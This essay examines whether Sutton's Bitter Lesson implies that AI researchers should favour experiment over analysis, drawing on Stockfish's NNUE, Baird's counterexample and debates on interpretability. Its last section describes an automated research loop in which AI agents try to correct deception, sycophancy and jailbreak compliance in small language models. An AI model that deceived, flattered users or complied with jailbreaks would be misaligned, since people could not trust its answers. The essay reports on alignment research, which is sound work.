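Stockfish, a free chess program developed by volunteers, searches ahead and evaluates the positions it reaches, as Deep Blue did. Until 2020 it evaluated them with a formula that people had written by hand, with terms for features such as king safety and pawn structure.

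Since 2013 the developers have tested changes on Fishtest, a system that distributes games across volunteers' computers. When a developer submits a change, the new version plays the old one, often tens of thousands of times, until the results meet a statistical threshold for accepting or rejecting the change. By April 2015 Fishtest had played more than 165 million games, using over 250 years of processor time. Few research groups have followed the norm so strictly. Developers could base a change on a strong player's opinion about rooks, but it still had to pass this test.

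This worked very well. Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, was 50 Elo points stronger than the previous version, according to Stockfish's release notes, and 150 points stronger than the version that had lost a match to AlphaZero two years earlier. Elo is the rating scale for chess players, and a 50-point lead means an expected score of about 57%. Some of the improvement came from better search, but there was little sign that the hand-written approach had reached its limit.

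That August the developers added a small neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which programmers had first used for shogi, or Japanese chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that the network takes basic facts about the position as input and learns from the evaluations of millions of positions. A typical move changes only a few of those inputs, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

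In 60,000 quick games on Fishtest, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a lead of about 93 Elo. A second test of 40,000 games, with more time and eight processor threads, gave a lead of 89 Elo. This one change gained almost twice as much Elo as the whole Stockfish 11 release. The gap later grew to about 250 Elo, according to a copy of the Stockfish wiki on the chess site Lichess, which gives the version with the network an expected score of about 81%.

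Fishtest's results were correct. Each test measured whether a small change made the current program stronger, and a long series of these tests led to an excellent hand-written evaluation. None of them compared the whole approach with a different one. A supporter of the research norm can fairly reply that the better approach passed Fishtest's tests as soon as someone submitted it. But that person had to look beyond small improvements, and the test results gave no reason to do so. AlphaZero's victory was a stronger hint, though it took more than two and a half years to have this effect.

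Sutton calls earlier work of this kind "a colossal waste", which seems too harsh for Stockfish. Its hand-written evaluation made it one of the best chess programs in the world for years on people's own computers, and a learned evaluation could not replace it there until someone found a fast enough network. Stockfish does fit his broader pattern, because built-in knowledge helped at every step, the developers could measure the improvement, and a learned method then overtook it.

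Stockfish's developers kept the old evaluation unchanged for three more years, partly hoping it would suggest new inputs for the network. By July 2023, the program used it only in positions where one side was far ahead in material, because its speed mattered more than its accuracy there. They deleted it that month. *Remove classical evaluation*, the note on the change, explains that the ideas for new inputs had not worked out and that the code made up roughly a quarter of the program.

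Stockfish's developers removed the last of its hand-written chess knowledge even though tests showed that the program played slightly worse without it. In three matches of 100,000 games each, the version without the old code was weaker by 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo, and the margins of error excluded zero every time. The developers accepted the loss because it was tiny, the code was not worth maintaining, and they expected the code to matter even less when the program had more computing time per move.

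In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a discussion on the TalkChess forum, a developer of the related program ShashChess objected to the removal. The developer said that the old evaluation had about a dozen factors that matched human thinking and that users could switch on or off, whereas the network is a black box. Fishtest measures only playing strength, so its results could not have reflected this difference.

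Stockfish's developers have since brought back some human choices. Stockfish 18 gave the network extra inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 removed some of those as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. As with convolution, people chose these inputs but the network still learns the evaluation, so they are only a mild exception to the design claim.

### Why a fair experiment can pick the losing method

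The same thing can happen with perfect measurements. Suppose a hand-built method scores 60 + 2*x* on some task and a general method scores 30 + 8*x*, where *x* is the base-10 logarithm of the available compute. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the design claim.

| Compute | *x* | Hand-built method | General method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units (today) | 3 | 66 | 54 |
| 100,000 units | 5 | 70 | 70 |
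| 10 million units | 7 | 74 | 86 |

A laboratory that compares the two methods today finds the hand-built one ahead by 12 points. Repeating the comparison a thousand times will make the estimate of that lead more precise but won't change which method wins. With a hundred times as much compute, the two methods score the same, and with a hundred times more than that, the general method leads by 12 points.

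Sutton's second historical observation, that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, implies that today's experiments will usually favor methods that use it. If he is right, a researcher who gives no weight to untested arguments will keep choosing these methods, despite his warning, until there is enough compute to test the alternatives properly. The design claim can therefore be true while the strictest version of the research norm is a bad guide to which method to develop.

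A defender of experiment might rightly suggest that the laboratory test at several scales, but the laboratory would still have to extrapolate to find where the scores cross. At *x* = 2 the hand-built method leads by 18 points, 64 to 46. At *x* = 3 it leads by 12, and if the lead keeps shrinking by six points for every tenfold increase in compute, it will be gone at *x* = 5. The laboratory measured the first two leads, but the crossing point depends on the assumption that both lines stay straight. That assumption is a forecast, one of the kinds of analysis that the norm ranks below experiment.

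The forecast is also sensitive to small measurement errors. If each measured lead could be off by two points, the lead might have fallen from 20 to 10, and the methods would cross after one more tenfold increase. Or it might have fallen from 16 to 14, and they would cross after seven more tenfold increases. At the rate Sutton uses, a doubling every 18 months, the wait is about five years in the first case and 35 in the second. The general method might also level off and never catch up. So the laboratory needs a reason to trust the straight lines, such as an understanding of why each method improves, and today's comparison doesn't provide one.

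None of this counts against the milder versions of the norm. A laboratory can spend most of its effort on experiments and still make decisions by extrapolating from the results.

### Baird's counterexample

Choosing a general method does not make analysis unnecessary either, as researchers in Sutton's field found. A reinforcement learning program often has to estimate the value of a state, which is the expected total reward from that state on, with later rewards counting for less. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, does this by adjusting each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The program can therefore learn without waiting for the final outcome.

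Large problems have too many states to estimate the value of each one separately, so the program calculates values from a smaller set of adjustable weights. A change for one state then alters the estimates for others. The program may also learn off-policy, estimating the value of one way of behaving from data produced by another. Each of these techniques is useful, but together they can make the estimates grow without limit.

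An invented example with two states and one weight, *w*, shows how. The estimated value is *w* in state A and 2*w* in state B. Every reward is zero, so the correct value of *w* is zero. The program's task is to evaluate the policy "go to B and stay there". It uses a discount factor of 0.9 and moves *w* by a tenth of the calculated correction at each update.

- On a step from A to B, the target is 0.9 × 2*w* = 1.8*w* and the current estimate is *w*. The estimate looks too low by 0.8*w*, so the update raises *w* by 8%.
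- On a step from B to B, the target is again 1.8*w*, but the estimate is 2*w*. It looks too high by 0.2*w*. Since B's value depends on twice the weight, the correction doubles to 0.4*w*, and the update lowers *w* by 4%.

A program that followed the policy would spend nearly all its time in B, and *w* would shrink to zero, as it should. But if the data come from behaviour that visits A and B equally often, each pair of updates multiplies *w* by 1.08 × 0.96, or about 1.037. After a hundred pairs, *w* is 37 times its starting value, and it keeps growing with further training.

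Baird (1995) published the best-known example of this kind in *Residual Algorithms*. It has seven states and eight weights, and the correct value of every state is zero. As *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (2023) points out, the weights can represent that answer exactly, so the failure isn't caused by a model that is too simple. The weights diverge even when the program uses exact averages in place of random samples, so unlucky data isn't the cause either. The counterexample is partly an experiment, since anyone can run it on a computer, but Baird found it by working out what would make the method fail, not by testing a useful application.

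Sutton, Szepesvári and Maei write in *A Convergent O(n) Algorithm for Off-policy Temporal-difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that people had often ignored the instability, and that the literature contained no report of outright divergence in an application. They still looked for an algorithm that could not diverge, because they thought the instability probably concealed "real but less obvious problems". A strict experimenter might instead have concluded that there was nothing to fix.

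They started from a weakness in the ordinary method, which treats its estimate for the next state as fixed even though the update changes that estimate too. As a result, it does not reliably reduce any one measure of error. They therefore chose a measure and derived an algorithm that goes downhill on it. If θ stands for the weights, φ for the numbers that describe the current state, and δ for the gap between target and estimate, then the average update is E[δφ]. At the solution the average update is zero, so they minimised its squared length:

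*J*(θ) = ‖E[δφ]‖²

In the two-state example, when both states are visited equally often, the average update is 0.2*w*. The ordinary method moves *w* in that direction, away from zero. The new measure is 0.04*w*², which is smallest at *w* = 0, so an algorithm that follows its slope downward moves *w* toward the correct answer.

The slope of *J* is a product of two averages. If a program estimates both from the same observation, their random errors are correlated, which biases the product. The gradient temporal-difference algorithm (GTD) avoids this bias by keeping a running estimate of one average and sampling the other. Sutton and his co-authors proved that, under certain conditions, GTD converges to the solution they wanted.

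They also required that the computation per step grow only in proportion to the number of weights. The existing stable methods needed computation that grew with the square of that number, which would mean about a trillion operations per step with the million features that some Go programs used. This analysis served the design claim, because the aim was a general method that stays practical as systems grow.

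The proof had not ruled out slow learning, and Sutton, Maei and colleagues (2009) report in *Fast Gradient-Descent Methods for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that GTD could be so slow in experiments that its practical value was in doubt. They derived two faster versions from a different measure of error. One of them, TDC, keeps the ordinary update and adds a correction term that starts at zero. On small problems and in a Go program with a million features, TDC learned about as fast as the ordinary method but used twice the computation.

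The convergence proofs assume that a certain matrix is invertible, but it cannot be in Baird's example, which has more weights than states. The theorems therefore do not strictly cover the case that made the problem famous, and researchers have had to check it by experiment. *High-probability sample complexities for policy evaluation with linear function approximation* (2023) reports 100 trials in which TDC brought the error below 0.01 within 100,000 steps, while the ordinary off-policy method diverged. *R-GTD* (2026) deals with cases where the matrix is not invertible. In 30 runs on Baird's example, its best version finished at an average distance of 0.73 from the correct weights, compared with 1.58 for GTD2, the other faster version from 2009.

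The success of deep Q-networks supports those who prefer experiment. These networks, which learned to play Atari games from the screen, combine all the risky techniques, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they inherit the danger. They still worked, with practical measures such as holding the target fixed for a while, and gradient methods never became standard in deep reinforcement learning. The field did not need Baird's analysis to make progress, but the analysis identified which combination of techniques was dangerous, which years of successful applications had not done.

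### Two meanings of "empiricism"

People confuse the two claims partly because "empiricism" can refer to either. An empiricist learner gets its knowledge from experience instead of having it built in, while an empiricist inquirer trusts only experiment and observation. Sutton wants machines to be empiricist learners, and the research norm is that researchers should be empiricist inquirers. Hutter designed an extreme empiricist learner entirely by proof. The Stockfish developers were strict empiricist inquirers, but they spent years improving a program that learned nothing about how to judge a position.

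The computer scientist Judea Pearl, known for his mathematics of cause and effect, criticizes what he calls radical empiricism. In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) takes his definition from a lecturer who said that "all knowledge comes from observed data", whether through our own senses or through culture and genes. This is empiricism in the learner's sense. The research agenda he describes is to start with something like a simple organism, give it data, and wait for intelligence to evolve.

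He gives three arguments against it. First, evolution is too slow for problems such as the early COVID-19 pandemic, when data were sparse and officials had to act on existing models of how diseases spread. Second, knowledge must end up in a form that can answer the questions people ask, and a machine cannot predict the effects of actions from patterns of probability alone. For example, barometers fall before storms, but a machine cannot work out from that pattern, however much data it has, whether pushing the needle down would bring rain. Third, the results have to make sense to human users, who think in terms of cause and effect.

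Sutton could accept the first argument as another case of short-term help. The second is more serious, because more compute cannot extract information that the data do not contain. But it applies mainly to learners that only watch. A reinforcement learning program acts and observes the results, so it can find out what happens when it pushes the needle.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio raised this point in emails that Pearl added to his 2020 blog post of the same title. Bengio wanted machines that could discover causes for themselves, as babies and chimpanzees do, partly because what we think we know is sometimes wrong. Pearl answered that a baby learns more than a chimpanzee from the same experience because it is born with a richer template for organizing that experience. Bengio agreed and said he would call the template an inductive bias. They were discussing the subject of the design claim,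 how much to build into a learner, and neither suggested that researchers should do without theory.

Pearl moves between the two senses when he writes that radical empiricism is "a bad strategy for machine learning research". He means that researchers should not try to build learners that rely on data alone, but out of context the phrase sounds like a complaint about researchers who only run experiments. He also cites Lipton's 2015 article as an example of people who see neural networks as a triumph of radical empiricism. But Lipton was praising empiricism in researchers. He argued that "well-founded intuitions paired with rigorous empirical study" could produce systems that work without guarantees, and he welcomed theory wherever it was available. The two senses are easy to confuse in deep learning because it is the only cell of the table that combines both kinds of empiricism.

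In *The Immortal Science of ML* (2025), the philosopher of science Mel Andrews starts from the inquirer's sense. Andrews calls the view that science should reduce or even eliminate theoretical input the "theory-free ideal", and objects to the claim that machine learning finally makes this possible. "Theory" here includes any prior idea of what the data are about.

The argument against this ideal is that a machine learning system must make assumptions to generalize from examples it has seen to new ones. Philosophers have recognised since David Hume that such generalization requires assumptions, and the "no free lunch" theorems support a similar conclusion mathematically. Suppose a learner has seen the bits 0, 0, 0 and every possible sequence is equally likely. The next bit is then as likely to be 1 as 0, so every rule for predicting it is right half the time. A learner can do better only if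 the world has some regularity and the learner's assumptions fit it.

This shows that nobody gets results from data alone, but not that designers must build in much domain knowledge. Solomonoff induction satisfies the theorem with a preference for short programs and no domain knowledge. Andrews also denies that inference can be more or less theoretical, arguing that it always needs both theory and data. If Andrews is right, the rows of the table cannot stand for amounts of theory in general, but they can still distinguish a program that contains hand-written rules about pawns from one that learns what pawns are worth.

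Andrews supports the argument with two cases that bear on different claims. The successful one is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its designers gave it data about how related proteins have evolved, an architecture made for the task, and a training objective that penalised impossible bond geometry. These are forms of built-in knowledge, so the case bears on the design claim, and it is fairly strong evidence that such knowledge can help a great deal. It is less clear that the help is permanent, because AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, dropped some of the specialised components and predicted a wider range of molecules.

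The failure concerns how researchers interpret results. Biologists who measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells often compress the data into a two-dimensional picture and look for clusters. They like these methods partly because the methods seem free of human assumptions. In 2021 the computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter applied the usual procedure to a shape they already knew. The picture hid the original structure and showed groupings that did not exist. An experiment exposed the problem, but Chari and Pachter first had to suspect that the procedure distorted the data and think of a test that would reveal it.

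## Three arguments from the design claim to the research norm

Getting from the design claim to the research norm requires an added assumption, or bridging premise. People seldom write it down, so the three arguments below are reconstructions. The first relies on the wording of Sutton's essay, the second on the record of the researchers he criticizes, and the third on the complexity of minds.

### The argument from the text

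1. Sutton tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about what minds contain, to leave that search to their methods, and to stop wasting their time.
2. *Bridging premise:* advice to researchers about what to put into an AI system is also advice about how to find things out.
3. So researchers who accept the essay should prefer experiment to analysis.

The bridging premise looks plausible because Sutton addresses researchers. He writes "we" and says that the field is still making the same mistakes. He also tells them to "stop trying to find simple ways to think about the contents of minds", and gives space and objects as examples. Quoted alone, that instruction seems to concern thinking instead of building, so it sounds like a rule against theory.

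In the next two sentences, however, Sutton explains that space, objects and the rest belong to the endlessly complex outside world and are "not what should be built in". He is warning against building simple ideas about these things into a machine. This advice rules out programming a tidy theory of objects into a robot, but not working out why a learning algorithm diverges, because learning algorithms are among the "meta-methods" that he wants people to build. He did this kind of work himself on temporal-difference learning.

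The passage still gives defenders of the norm some support, because it discourages one kind of analysis, the search for a short theory of what minds know, at least when the theory is meant as a design for AI. It is less clear whether the passage also discourages psychologists who want such a theory in order to explain people, since Sutton doesn't discuss them.

Sutton says that a good method can find approximations to the world's complexity, "but the search for them should be by our methods, not by us". "Them" refers to the approximations, such as the value function that a Go program learns through self-play. People still have to invent the self-play method, and Sutton doesn't say here whether they should do so by proof or by trial and error.

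Sutton called the effort to make systems work "the way the researchers thought their own minds worked" a "colossal waste of researcher's time". Much of that effort was experimental. Researchers ran their chess and speech programs, measured the results and made changes, as Stockfish's developers later did on a much larger scale. If Sutton were condemning a research method, he would be condemning a great deal of testing along with the theorizing.

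Sutton's last sentence suggests otherwise. He complains that building in our discoveries makes it "harder to see how the discovering process can be done". This wouldn't matter to someone who cared only about whether systems work, but it matters to Sutton because he wants researchers to understand discovery. Earlier, he also says that to resist the field's mistakes, "we have to understand the appeal of these mistakes".

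The best reply is that researchers could also gain understanding from experiments, by removing the built-in knowledge, running the system and watching how it learns. That's true, but the argument works only if Sutton favors experiment in the text, and he doesn't say which route to take.

The essay is also awkward to cite in support of the strictest version of the norm, the zero-weight rule, because Sutton reports no experiment in it. He explains four histories by the falling price of computation and forecasts that the pattern will continue. A researcher who followed the zero-weight rule could not let the essay influence what to build next. The milder versions don't have this problem, because past results are observations and a supporter of the effort rule can learn from them.

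### The argument from track record

1. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision trusted their own understanding when they chose designs.
2. Systems built on general methods beat those designs.
3. *Bridging premise:* people whose insight misled them about design will probably go wrong in other kinds of analysis too.
4. So researchers should distrust analysis in general and rely on experiment.

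This argument is better, because it doesn't depend on what Sutton meant and a track record is a sensible way to judge a source of advice. We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to judge how much this record proves. The answer depends on how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, compared with how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false.

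Here the hypothesis is that analysis is a poor guide in AI research generally, and the evidence is the defeat of the hand-built designs. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially gives the hypothesis a 50% probability and thinks the defeat was 90% likely if it is true. Their updated probability then depends on how likely they think the defeat was if analysis is a good guide.

| Chance of the defeat if analysis is a good guide | Calculation | New probability that analysis is a poor guide |
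|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.35) | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10) | 0.82 |

The history hardly matters in the first case but is strong evidence in the second. Which case applies depends on whether the hand-built designs would have lost even if researchers had generally been good analysts.

Sutton's explanation is that built-in knowledge helped until computation became much cheaper, which suggests they probably would have. A chess programmer in 1985 could have been right about chess and about what would win the next tournament, and still have backed the approach that eventually lost. This looks more like the case with 0.7.

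A defender can fairly answer that treating the supply of computation as constant was itself bad analysis, since Gordon Moore had described the trend in chips in 1965. If this lowers the 0.7 to 0.5, the new probability rises from 0.56 to 0.64. But these researchers needed a better forecast. More experiments would not have corrected them, because methods with built-in knowledge were ahead in the experiments of the time, as in the example of the crossing curves. Under the norm, experiment is the better guide, but in this history someone who extrapolated the price of computation would have done best.

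Having four examples instead of one helps less than it seems to. If the examples were independent, and each were 90% likely under one hypothesis and 70% likely under the other, together they would raise the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.73. But cheaper computation contributed to all four defeats, so the examples are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

Sutton also chose these cases because the hand-built methods had lost. Anyone who searches seventy years of AI research can expect to find four such cases, whether analysis is a good guide or a poor one. If finding them was nearly certain either way, the probability stays close to 0.5.

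The way people recognize new cases adds to the problem. Nottingham writes in *The Bitter Lesson six years on* that the lesson "only becomes legible in hindsight", when a single paper makes a decade of handcrafted work obsolete. If handcrafted methods still lead in a field, people can always say that such a paper hasn't appeared there yet, so the field never counts as a counterexample.

The blog post *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out that the four fields also have goals that are unusually easy to measure. A chess game has a clear winner, a transcript either matches the speech or doesn't, and people can label most of what appears in a photograph. Most organizations, by contrast, have great trouble defining their goals. Experiments are most reliable where there is a clear score, so these fields are weak evidence of how well experiments work on questions that have no agreed score,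 such as whether an explanation is correct.

A week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson* that the winning systems still relied on human insight. People had designed the convolution in vision networks, chose a suitable architecture and training procedure for most new problems, and labeled the training images with what they wanted the system to learn. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to leave all this out, because the human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere.

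Brooks meant this as an objection to the design claim, but it only partly succeeds, because a convolutional network still learns its own features. It is a stronger objection to the argument from track record, because if the winning methods also depended on insight, the record contains successes of insight as well as failures.

Kyunghyun Cho described one such success to Goldblum and colleagues. A neural network learns from an error signal that passes backward through its layers, and in a deep network the signal can shrink at each layer until the early layers hardly learn. Researchers identified this vanishing gradient problem in the early 1990s, and Sepp Hochreiter and Yoshua Bengio studied it throughout the decade. The remedy was to add connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged, so that the signal has a path where it doesn't shrink. Transformers, the networks behind today's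 language models, rely on these connections. So the history of the general methods that won includes years of careful analysis of why training failed.

A fair comparison would count successes like this one, along with experimental failures like the misleading optimizer tests. Sutton's examples support the narrower conclusion that experts' ideas about how to play chess or recognize speech were poor blueprints for machines.

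### The argument from complexity

1. The contents of minds are irredeemably complex.
2. Training gives a large neural network contents that are complex in the same way.
3. *Bridging premise:* if what a trained system contains is too complex for a simple theory, so is the way it trains and behaves.
4. So researchers can only run systems and see what happens.

One experiment shows why the bridging premise needs defending. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) mentions a small network that learned modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 plus 5 is 2. Researchers took the network apart and found that it represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation, which is a discovery about what the network contains. But the network had memorized its training examples long before it suddenly began to get new ones right, a pattern called "grokking". To explain that delay, the researchers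 needed an account of how training behaves.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws a similar distinction between "Domain Theory" and "Model Theory". For a network that predicts protein shapes, domain theory is about proteins, and the network may have learned some of it. Model theory is about how neural networks generalize and represent the world. Sutton's remark about the contents of minds is a warning about domain theory.

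There are good reasons, one of them mathematical, to doubt that anyone will find a simple and complete theory of a large network's contents. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) measures a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. On this measure, any explanation much simpler than the model must fail on some inputs. A short explanation that always gave the right output would itself be a short program for the model, so the model would not have been complex. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further and argues that a model's valuable part and its unexplainable part are identical.

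The practical record is discouraging too. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, neuron by neuron or circuit by circuit. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes DeepMind's attempt on a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, researchers found a group of neurons that seemed to be involved in one task, but those neurons performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Preetum Nakkiran told Goldblum and colleagues that he doesn't expect anyone to ever write a program by hand, without using data, that comes close to the strongest trained models.

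None of these critics concludes that people should stop analysing networks. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* still recommends interpretability research to narrow the most dangerous blind spots. AI Frontiers recommends studying patterns across many neurons at once, much as meteorologists study weather without tracking molecules. The mathematical result also allows for a simple explanation that is almost always right, although AI Frontiers warns that the danger often lies in the rare exceptions.

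Complex contents can also come from a process that is easy to describe. A Go network trained entirely by self-play may have millions of weights. Yet the rules of Go, the training code and the starting random numbers are enough to reproduce them all, provided the computer does the calculation in exactly the same way. By the measure just described, the network is quite simple. The short description completely specifies how the network was produced, though it doesn't explain why the network ranks one move above another. A remaining question is whether anyone can predict what such a process will do without running it.

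### Whether training can have a theory

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give a more direct argument for pessimism. They don't infer anything from the contents of a trained network. They argue that training is itself a complex system, like an ecosystem or the weather, and they base this on three features of it:

- Training depends heavily on how researchers choose the initial weights. In one study, a network learned with one method of choosing them and failed to learn with another.
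- Training involves feedback. The update to each weight depends on all the other weights, and then changes the conditions for the next round of updates.
- Training can be very sensitive to data. In another study, an invisible change to a single training image flipped a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

Researchers can inspect every weight and know the exact rule that updates it, so more access would not make training easier to understand. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the difficulty may be irreducible.

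Simon and colleagues also say that nothing about training is hidden and that complexity is the obstacle, but they expect a theory anyway. The theory, which they call "learning mechanics", would describe averages and totals, such as a network's overall error, instead of individual weights, as physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature. As evidence, they cite simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, infinite-size limits such as the one behind µP, and regularities that appear in very different networks.

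A simple formula that Stein and Raidl use shows how both sides could be right. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 gives 0.530 and a starting value of 0.52 gives 0.996. A rough measurement of the starting value is therefore not enough to predict a value far along the sequence. Yet mathematicians can calculate how often the values fall in any given range, and that frequency is the same for almost every starting value. About a fifth of the values in the sequence, for example, are above 0.9. In the same way, a theory of training might predict the final error or the best learning rate without predicting a single weight. Stein and Raidl themselves call the search for the right level of detail a promising route.

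Both papers discuss the "edge of stability", which makes it a useful test. Suppose a network's error is shaped like a bowl with curvature *λ*, and training moves downhill with learning rate *η*. Each step then multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − *ηλ*. If *λ* is greater than 2/*η*, this factor is below −1, so every step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that in real networks the curvature tends to rise to about 2/*η* during training and hover there, while the error keeps falling unevenly. Keeping the curvature under 2/*η* had seemed the safe course.

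Stein and Raidl list this among the surprises that make training hard to understand. But Cohen, one of Simon's co-authors, has since helped to explain much of it. The effect had looked chaotic but turned out to follow a fairly simple rule. Once the oscillations are averaged out, training behaves like a smooth descent with an added penalty on curvature. Simon and colleagues count this as a mathematical understanding of the learning rate when every step uses the whole training set. They acknowledge that researchers have not fully extended it to training on random batches of data, which is how people train large models, or to optimizers like Adam.

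The example of the initial weights also helps the optimists more than Stein and Raidl suggest. Training was sensitive to its starting conditions, but a short calculation was enough to find good ones. The example comes from work by Kaiming He and colleagues in 2015, who calculated why the older method would fail. Their network used neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. With the older weights, this halves the average square of the signal at every layer, so after thirty layers only about a billionth is left. They doubled the variance of the initial weights to compensate, and the network learned.

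*Quick paper review*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, says there is a better case that some theory of learning mechanics will emerge than that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer describes methods like µP as the main practical success so far, but says that people could also have found them by experiment or with simple toy models. Engineers told the reviewer that this kind of theory had not helped them with language models. The reviewer also thinks learning mechanics offers no hope of recovering the algorithms that a particular network has learned, so it could not serve as a rigorous tool for auditing that network.

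Someone commenting on the review blamed the poor results on a focus on the learning process, and argued that the field needs a theory of data. The reviewer answered that the learner must matter too, since a rock doesn't generalize no matter how much data it gets. Simon and colleagues think the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of the learning process. They also admit that nobody can yet derive from first principles, in realistic settings, the exponent in a scaling law, which determines how fast error falls as compute grows. *Automation Without Understanding* says of the progress so far that "fragments are not a theory", and complains more broadly that researchers cannot predict which forms of reasoning will emerge at a given scale.

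The sceptics seem right about the present state of the theory. But the argument from complexity works only if researchers also need such a theory for their analysis to be useful, and often they don't. Zachary Lipton told Goldblum and colleagues that he could treat a trained predictor as a black box, make some assumptions about its performance, and still work out how to correct it when conditions change.

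The best defence of the norm here is Cho's comparison with medicine in the same survey. For most drugs, he said, nobody knows the exact mechanism, and doctors rely on randomized trials to find out whether they work. He thinks people could approve AI systems in a similar way. This is a strong argument for testing, and it shows that reliable knowledge doesn't always need an explanation. But Cho added that researchers must first define the condition and the patients very carefully. He also said that knowing the mechanism reduces the testing they need, because it helps them judge who else a drug might help and what harm it might do. His comparison therefore supports the testing rule better than it supports the stricter versions.

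Complexity also makes experiments harder to interpret. If small changes to the data or the starting weights can change the result, a handful of runs may not predict the next one well. Stein and Raidl report weaknesses that other researchers have found in machine-learning experiments. People often design the experiments in ways that favor the result they want, concentrate on performance, and define important concepts poorly. The assumptions behind their statistical tests also rarely hold. Stein and Raidl think complexity has pushed the field towards experiment, but they also think these weaknesses are part of why training is hard to understand.

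### A warning about introspection

The three arguments support only a limited warning about introspection. Sutton says that "building in how we think we think" fails in the long run, and there are reasons apart from the history of AI to distrust people's accounts of their own thinking. AI Frontiers observes that a driver who picks one parking space over another often can't say why. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the general point that "we know more than we can tell". The doctors whose rules went into medical programs in the 1970s had the same difficulty.

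So if a designer argues that a program should recognize faces in a certain series of steps because people seem to do it that way, colleagues should give the argument little weight until someone has tested it. The preference for experiment is justified in that case, but it doesn't extend to a researcher's calculation of how a signal shrinks from layer to layer, because the calculation doesn't depend on anyone's impression of how they think, and other people can check it.

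The warning does apply to language models that explain themselves. In the survey by Goldblum and colleagues, Cho and Melanie Mitchell said that a model's written explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. A researcher can check such an explanation by changing the factor it mentions and seeing whether the answer changes.

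## The argument from computing power, and AI systems that do research

A fourth argument is stronger than the other three because it applies Sutton's reasoning to research itself. Research is a search for methods and explanations that work, and search improves with compute. A laboratory with a hundred times as much compute can run a hundred times as many experiments, but its staff can't think a hundred times as much. So as compute gets cheaper, researchers should move their effort from analysis to experiment. Those who keep relying on their own reasoning will fall behind, as did the chess programmers who relied on their knowledge of the game.

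The argument is especially persuasive when an AI system does the research. A person's opinions about which experiments look promising are then a kind of built-in knowledge, and if the design claim is right, a system without them will eventually do better. But the argument for the research norm also depends on the assumptions that more experiments keep producing better research and that analysis cannot scale with compute as experimentation does.

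### Research taste and the number of attempts

"Research taste" is a person's judgement about which problems and ideas are worth pursuing. In May 2026 Jiaxin Wen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley (not the Wen who re-tested optimizers), said that human research taste matters less as compute grows.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could be true. Suppose a researcher with good taste has ideas that work 10% of the time, a researcher without it has ideas that work 5% of the time, and each idea succeeds or fails independently.

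| Ideas tried | Chance that at least one works, poor taste | Chance that at least one works, good taste |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

A researcher with good taste is twice as likely to succeed as one without it if each can make only one attempt, but with a hundred attempts each, both are almost certain to find something that works.

This assumes that a test can identify which ideas worked. Suppose instead that the test passes every good idea but also 5% of the bad ones. A hundred ideas from the researcher with good taste will give, on average, 10 real successes and 4.5 false ones, so 69% of the apparent successes are real. A hundred from the other researcher will give 5 real successes and 4.75 false ones, so 51% are real. Trying a hundred times as many ideas doesn't change either percentage. With more compute, researchers can repeat the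 test and reject ideas that passed by luck, but repetition can't remove a flaw that affects every run. So whether taste loses its value depends on the quality of the test.

### How an automated research loop works

In automated research, AI systems propose, run and judge experiments or proofs with little human direction. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe a loop of this kind. Its task was to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models. They included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Five AI agents, all running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent repeated four steps for up to 48 hours:

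1. **Propose.** The agent reads a survey of published methods and the results so far, searches the web, and ranks a few ideas. It describes the best one in a short paper and writes the code. Other copies of the model check the code against the rules and the paper.
2. **Run.** The code trains a small language model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
3. **Score.** A separate program tests the trained model on three to five benchmarks for the bad behaviour. It also checks that the model hasn't become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
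4. **Select.** The result goes onto a shared leaderboard with the code, so that any of the five agents can build on it in the next round.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(trained model's score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

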